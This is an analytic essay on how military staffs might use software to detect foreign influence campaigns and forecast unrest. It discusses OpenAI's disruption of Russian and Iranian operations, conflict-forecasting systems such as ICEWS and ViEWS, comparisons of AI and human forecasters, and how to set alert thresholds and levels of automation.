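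INCAS, short for Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking, began around 2021 and dealt with whole campaigns instead of single items. It was meant to help analysts detect and track foreign governments' influence campaigns with a stated level of confidence. Software would search posts in several languages for signs of an agenda, such as a repeated grievance or an appeal to a particular emotion. It would then group the people who responded according to their values and concerns, and help analysts link posts across platforms and months into a possible campaign.

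INCAS was sensibly designed to leave the conclusion to the analyst. Its public results are mainly research papers on separate parts of the problem, so they provide little basis for judging how often an analyst using the whole system would reach the right conclusion.

### A front organisation with real staff

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Russian operators used an invented manager, Mia Clark, to run the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed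 nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by its staff. A test for machine-written text would have correctly classed those articles as human. It might have flagged the Iranian articles, which the operators polished with ChatGPT, but plenty of honest writers polish their English the same way.

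Another part of the Russian operation would also have passed most other tests. Operators posing as education officials in Peru told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish report on it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. A fact-checker would have confirmed that the event took place, and a deepfake detector would have had nothing to find in a genuine photograph of it. Because news outlets had picked up the story, the operators didn't need a network of fake accounts to spread it.

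The operators gave themselves away by using ChatGPT for office work, mostly to write reports to their superiors. They wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and used VPNs to hide their location and get round OpenAI's ban on access from Russia. They also asked repeatedly about Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, and claimed credit for stunts that others had already linked to it. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible. The claims of credit are weak evidence because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

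In the Iranian case, the operators wrote their prompts in Persian. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that X's records showed one invented journalist's account connecting through a "West Asia android app", and that Instagram's records placed the account in Iran. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but couldn't identify the firm or its client. Both attributions identified a country but not a specific organisation.

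### How much a set of clues is worth

Several clues together can be weaker evidence than they seem. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light found in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The operators also wrote prompts in Russian, and one asked for summaries in Russian.

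Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a campaign is Russian, then finds three clues, each ten times more likely to appear if the campaign is Russian than if it isn't. If the clues are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 1,000 and gets 100 to 1. But all three may show only that somebody involved reads Russian, as many people outside Russia do. In that case they count as one clue, and the odds are even. Software that treats every clue as independent would report near-certainty in both cases.

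OpenAI had other evidence, including records of how the accounts connected to its service, and judged it "very likely" that they originated in Russia. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but said it could not determine their relationship to the operators. A military staff should be equally willing to leave part of an attribution undetermined.

Different companies can supply more independent clues. OpenAI began one 2025 investigation, described in *Operation "Uncle Spam"*, after a lead from Meta. Meta sees what accounts do on its own platforms but not what their owners type into ChatGPT. A headquarters with only the public posts would have had neither company's data. To most readers, the Social Research Center looked like a small research website with real authors.

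### Wrong accusations and the monitoring of citizens

Some of the people most closely linked to a disinformation campaign are its victims. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the International Burke Institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. A program that scored people by their links to a front organisation would rate these experts as suspects, along with the Social Research Center's staff.

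Accusations can also discredit honest opinion. From 2017, a public dashboard called Hamilton 68 tracked about 600 unnamed Twitter accounts that its creators linked to Russian influence. Twitter staff worked out which accounts were on the list and believed many belonged to ordinary users, according to internal emails that journalists released in 2023. The creators replied that they had never said Russia controlled every account. By then, news organisations had often reported the dashboard's topics as the work of Russian bots.

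In a war zone, a wrong accusation can get someone detained or worse, as the Human Terrain System's network maps could. It can also deprive a force of the information it most needs, because residents who learn that criticism gets them flagged will stop reporting what they see.

The armed forces face tighter limits at home. The Pentagon's intelligence units may collect information about Americans only for authorised purposes and under special procedures, and Congress bars the department from spending money on propaganda inside the United States without specific authority. Campaigns that impersonate citizens make these limits harder to comply with, because finding the impostors means examining the people they imitate. Most of the 19,900 innocent accounts in the worked example could belong to Americans.

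In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published a whistleblower's claim that the British army's 77th Brigade had monitored British citizens' posts about Covid-19. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a national centre to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile states' disinformation. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, a civilian department, is leading the early work. Civilian leadership of domestic monitoring is better than military leadership, although a civilian detector would wrongly flag just as many people.

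### The cost of slow review

The best argument for letting software act alone is that a campaign spreads while people deliberate. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found in 2018 that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Suppose 1,000 people in the port city have seen the rumour about mined ships and its audience doubles every half hour. After 30 minutes, 2,000 people will have seen it, and after four hours of review, 256,000. Real rumours slow down as they run out of new readers, but a delay still lets them reach far more people before a correction appears.

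Some responses, however, need only evidence that is quicker to gather. Once the force knows that the ships are safe, it can answer the rumour with a video of divers inspecting the hulls, even if it does not know who started the rumour or whether that person believed it. Naming a government requires attribution, which may take months, but the force loses little by delaying the accusation.

Sometimes it is right not to respond to disinformation. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion. The Burke Institute's social media posts typically drew few views, and a prominent official denial could have exposed many more people to them.

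### How far to automate each task

| Task | Suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding false claims | Propose | Software can gather evidence quickly, but it may be out of date |
| Detecting synthetic media | Report | Software can score every item, provided that it only adds a label and removes nothing |
| Finding coordinated accounts | Propose | A list of suspects may consist mostly of innocent people |
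| Attributing a campaign | Propose for clues, manual for the conclusion | Clues may share a source, and an enemy can plant them |
| Choosing a response | Approve for factual corrections, manual for accusations | The force can retract a correction more easily than an accusation |

A force could raise some of these levels in an emergency. If officers have agreed in advance on the wording and the evidence required, software could publish a correction under "veto", which gives the duty officer five minutes to stop it. "Veto" would be dangerous for software that removes posts from an intelligence feed, like the port city's detector, because nobody outside the headquarters would see the mistake and complain.

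## Detecting trends and warning of crises

The detector that removed residents' posts also weakened the port city's unrest warning tool, which used the filtered sentiment feed. "Early warning" covers three tasks. Noticing means detecting that something has changed, such as a jump in the number of street fights. Forecasting means estimating the chance of a future event, such as a riot by Friday. Warning means telling someone who can act, in time for them to do so. Software can do much of the noticing and a growing share of the forecasting, but when to warn depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed riot would do.

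### From news reports to event data

Many of these systems start from event data, records of who did what to whom, and when. Cooley explains in *Read and Clean ICEWS Coded Event Data* that software collects newswire reports and matches them to standard lists of actors and actions. A report that police fired tear gas at dockworkers on Tuesday becomes a row with four entries: police, use of force, dockworkers and the date. Some datasets have more than a million rows.

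A program detects a change by comparing the latest count with the usual range. Suppose the port city averages 40 reported confrontations a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread around the average) of 8. A program set to alert at three standard deviations above average would alert at 64. If the counts follow a bell curve, they will reach that level by chance about once in two years. But a tool that tracks 500 counts, one for each combination of district and type of event, will produce about 20 false alerts a month.

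An alert may also mean either that fighting has spread or that a news agency has sent a second reporter. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, consider the details of recorded events reasonably accurate, but it is often hard to tell what share of the violence goes unreported. That share depends on what editors find newsworthy and whether information can reach reporters. A force that drives journalists out of a city can therefore make the city look calmer in the data.

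ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, was a large American attempt to turn event data into forecasts. DARPA started it in 2007 and the Office of Naval Research later funded it, according to Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013). Ward (2012) reports that its forecasts went to the staffs of the US combatant commands. WIRED criticised it in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, although at the time it covered only Asia. Lockheed Martin later advertised six-month forecasts for 167 countries and five kinds of crisis, including insurgency and rebellion. The company said the system combined more than 80 models and was over 90 per cent accurate.

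That figure is hard to interpret. Crises are rare, so a program that always forecast calm could also be over 90 per cent accurate. To judge ICEWS, a commander would need to know what share of new crises it caught, how many false alarms it raised, and how much better it did than a forecast that nothing would change.

### Continued violence and new violence

Violence is much easier to forecast in a country that has just had some. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, defined an outbreak as a conflict death in a country that had gone at least a month without one. The monthly risk of an outbreak was close to 40 per cent just after violence stopped. It fell to 0.5 per cent after two years and about 0.2 per cent after ten. Almost 90 per cent of outbreaks came within two years of the previous violence.

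Mueller and Rauh trained a program on more than 4 million news articles, reduced to topics such as terrorism and trade. They also gave it three facts about how long ago a country had last seen violence of different severity. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, the program forecast outbreaks in about 190 countries using only earlier information. The table gives the program's AUC, which here measures how reliably it ranks months before an outbreak above months before continued peace (0.5 is no better than guessing).

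| Information used | All countries | Countries with no conflict death for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Time since past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, the simple baseline, time since past violence, did as well as the full model. In countries with a long peace, the baseline did no better than guessing, and all the useful information came from the news. Before outbreaks in these countries, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months, and less about trade and the economy. A headquarters that sees only the overall score of 0.92 therefore learns almost nothing about whether the system can warn it of an outbreak in a country with a long peace.

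Even a good forecaster of rare events raises many false alarms. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that catches almost 90 per cent of civil wars a year ahead and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the other cases. Civil wars begin in roughly 2 per cent of cases, so about 92 per cent of the model's warnings would be false alarms.

Better local data may not make new outbreaks of violence easier to predict. Mueller and Rauh cite a study by Bazzi and colleagues, who had unusually rich data on two countries and still predicted them poorly.

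### The ViEWS contests

ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict and runs contests between forecasting models. In its first contest, teams predicted how the number of deaths would change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of their models scored worse on common measures than a baseline that always predicted no change.

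In the second contest, 13 teams submitted 24 entries forecasting deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, either by country or by squares about 55 kilometres across. They used data up to April 2024. Each entry had to give a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, rather than a single number. A 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but call for very different preparations. The organisers' baselines included forecasting zero deaths everywhere, repeating the last observed figure, and using the past 12 months' figures as the range of possibilities.

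These baselines are hard to beat because of how the contest's main score works. If a forecast gives a probability *p* of *D* deaths and otherwise predicts none, it scores *p*² × *D* when nobody dies and (1 − *p*)² × *D* when *D* people die. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 101 people die in one month out of every 100 and nobody dies in the others. A program that always forecasts zero deaths averages 1.01. One that correctly forecasts a 1 per cent risk of 101 deaths every month averages 1.00, which is hardly any better, although only the second program ever indicates danger.

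Mittermaier and colleagues, who work at a crisis early-warning centre at the German armed forces' university in Munich, entered a competition with models that forecast deaths in 13,110 squares across Africa and the Middle East. On test data from 2018 to 2023, the models nearly always beat baselines drawn from past violence, but by tiny margins. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the monthly figures in their training data were above zero, and the team's simulation suggests that margins this small reflect sizeable differences in quality. The models' lead was also clear when the team compared only countries and years in which violence occurred.

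*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the location and timing of past violence. It outperformed the 2020 ViEWS model on the main measure for both systems, even though ViEWS also used political and economic data. Both clearly beat a no-change baseline on most measures, but the baseline remained competitive on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). When an event is rare, always forecasting zero probability earns a very good Brier score, so a cautious baseline does well on this measure.

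These systems are more useful for deciding which regions to watch than for running an evacuation. Mittermaier and colleagues note that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt. The port city's staff already know their city is at risk, but they need to know which streets will be dangerous tonight. A monthly forecast for a 55-kilometre square cannot provide that.

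### Language models and expert forecasters

A language model can analyze current news reports as well as older data. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compared models that forecast violence using only what they learned in training with models that also received recent data and a summary of three months of news. The extra material improved their overall scores and their estimates of deaths.

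Most of the evidence on language models comes from general forecasting questions. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions use a database of armed conflict. In 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on past rounds of ForecastBench, but called the test relatively easy. Superforecasters still led the public leaderboard by 0.017 points in early 2026, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters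 on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had drawn level by July.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not competed since. The institute accounts for this gap with a statistical adjustment, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with so many entries some system will eventually win by luck.

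On the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' answers. This avoids the problem of old human forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
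|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the latest results, four of the ten professional forecasters still individually ranked above every AI system (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). But the best systems are now close to the best people, and some former sceptics agree. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with top forecasters on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they could not. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the claim fits the Metaculus results.

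A headquarters should not assume that these results carry over to a city under fire. Typical Metaculus questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. Such subjects get plenty of news coverage, and there is usually no enemy spreading lies about them. Many ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters are given the market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard reliably beat the price they were given. The superforecasters did not either, so this does not show that people are better. But there is no market on whether a riot will start at the port city's docks tomorrow, and a model's score on questions with a market price is weak evidence of how well it would forecast without one.

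### When a forecast justifies a warning

Suppose the unrest tool gives a 15 per cent chance of a riot at the docks tomorrow. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, on a scale where being right costs nothing. If the duty officer warns the commander, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the warning is a mistake only if there is no riot. If the officer stays silent, it is *p* × *M*. The officer should warn when

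(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent and the officer should warn. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent and the officer should stay silent, given the same forecast.

Data cannot settle whether a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm or only four. A false alarm may keep tired troops awake and delay the ships by a day, while a miss may get residents killed. Somebody has to decide how those harms compare, even if software detects the trends, makes the forecasts and sends the alerts. If nobody decides openly, the comparison will depend on the software's settings. Setting the alert threshold at *t* means counting a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 50 per cent, a common default in software that sorts cases into two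 groups, therefore counts a missed riot as no worse than a false alarm.

The threshold also depends on how effective the response to a warning would be. Suppose closing the docks does 1 unit of harm and a riot does 10. If closing them always prevents the riot, it is worth doing when the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it works only half the time, it prevents 5 units of harm on average, and the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. Mueller and Rauh similarly conclude that governments with less effective ways to prevent conflict should intervene in fewer, riskier cases.

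A response should have a lower threshold if less is lost when it proves unnecessary. If a wasted patrol counts as a loss of only 0.1 and a patrol would discover the trouble in time, sending one is justified when the risk is just over 1 per cent. Using a single alert level for every response would lead to either too few patrols or too many dock closures.

This assumes that the tool's probabilities are right on average. If riots follow only 3 per cent of the time when the tool forecasts a 10 per cent chance, a threshold of 10 per cent will produce far more alarms than the commander intended.

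### False alarms and prevented riots

A low threshold produces many false alarms even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the average forecast behind an alert is 20 per cent, four out of five alerts will be false. Officers who have prepared for eight riots that never happened may ignore the ninth alert, a problem known as false-alarm fatigue. According to VoxEU, governments and international agencies also tolerate very few false positives because they have so little attention to spare.

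Fatigue makes false alarms more harmful, because each one reduces officers' trust in later warnings. If this raises the harm assigned to a false alarm from 1 to 1.5, the threshold rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. A staff could estimate the effect by recording how quickly officers open each alert and what they do about it. It could also send weaker alerts to an analyst, who can order a patrol, and only stronger ones to the commander.

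Some apparent false alarms are successes, because the warning led someone to prevent the event. These cases are a particular problem when developers retrain software on the outcomes of its warnings. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings, each with a 40 per cent chance of a riot, and troops respond and prevent 20 of the 40 riots that would have followed. After retraining, the tool gives the same danger signs a 20 per cent chance. If the threshold for a warning is 25 per cent, the warnings stop, the troops no longer respond and the riot rate returns to 40 per cent. The staff therefore need to record what they did after each warning, and the developers need to use that record when they retrain the tool.

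Responding to a warning can also cause the predicted event. Extra soldiers at the docks might provoke a confrontation that would not otherwise have happened, and the tool's forecast would then be counted as accurate.

### False patterns and shared sources

An enemy can exploit false-alarm fatigue. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal that autumn under cover of an exercise, Israeli intelligence judged war unlikely until almost the last moment. Historians give several reasons for that failure, but the case shows how an attacker can make real preparations look like earlier false alarms. A program that learns what is normal from recent months can be fooled in the same way. If the opposing force moves trucks towards the port city every Friday, the program will soon classify the movement as routine.

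False reports can also trigger an alarm. One invented story about a massacre could enter the event data, shift the news topics and appear in the summary that a language model reads. Three tools would then raise the alarm on the same morning, and the commander might mistake one lie for three separate warnings. The staff should count independent sources, not the number of tools that raised the alarm, for example by checking whether a drone or a patrol has seen what the news describes.

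Tools that share sources can also miss the same danger. Suppose the port city's unrest tool put the risk at 7 per cent because it lacked the residents' posts about the docks, and would have put it at 14 per cent with them. The alert threshold was 10 per cent, so the tool gave no alert. The sentiment feed lacked the same posts and also looked calm, so comparing the two tools would only have reassured the staff.

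Adding more tools does not reliably reduce errors, even when the tools make different mistakes. In the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best AI systems together scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 together scored −12.08. Wilson's figures suggest that a headquarters should choose a few forecasters with good records rather than average everything its suppliers offer.

### Dividing the unrest tool's work

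| Work | Suitable level | How it could work in the port city |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Report | The tool watches every district and displays each unusual change with the reports behind it |
| Forecasting | Report for frequent events, propose for rare ones | The tool updates the risk of road closures by itself, but an analyst checks the evidence behind a riot forecast |
| Setting thresholds | Manual | The commander compares the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm, after seeing how many alerts each threshold would have produced |
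| Warning | Report within the headquarters, approve for the public | An alert reaches the duty officer at once, but an officer approves any message to residents |
| Responding | Veto for sending a drone to look, manual for closing the docks | The drone leaves after two minutes unless someone stops it |

An algorithm should warn the duty officer without waiting for approval, because a late warning may be useless and the officer can dismiss a false one in seconds. A public warning is much harder to take back. Residents who hear that a riot is likely, for example, may rush to the docks before evacuation ships are ready.

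Software could reasonably make the riot forecast too, since the best AI systems now do about as well as professional forecasters. An analyst who changes the tool's 15 per cent to 8 on instinct may well make the forecast less accurate. The analyst is more useful checking what went into the forecast, because even an excellent forecaster will be wrong if someone has removed the most important posts. The tool can help by raising a separate alert when its inputs change, such as when a district goes silent or the detector suddenly discards ten times as many posts as usual. This alert doesn't depend on a forecast of unrest, and it would have given the port city's staff a reason to read the posts before the commander approved the order to sail.
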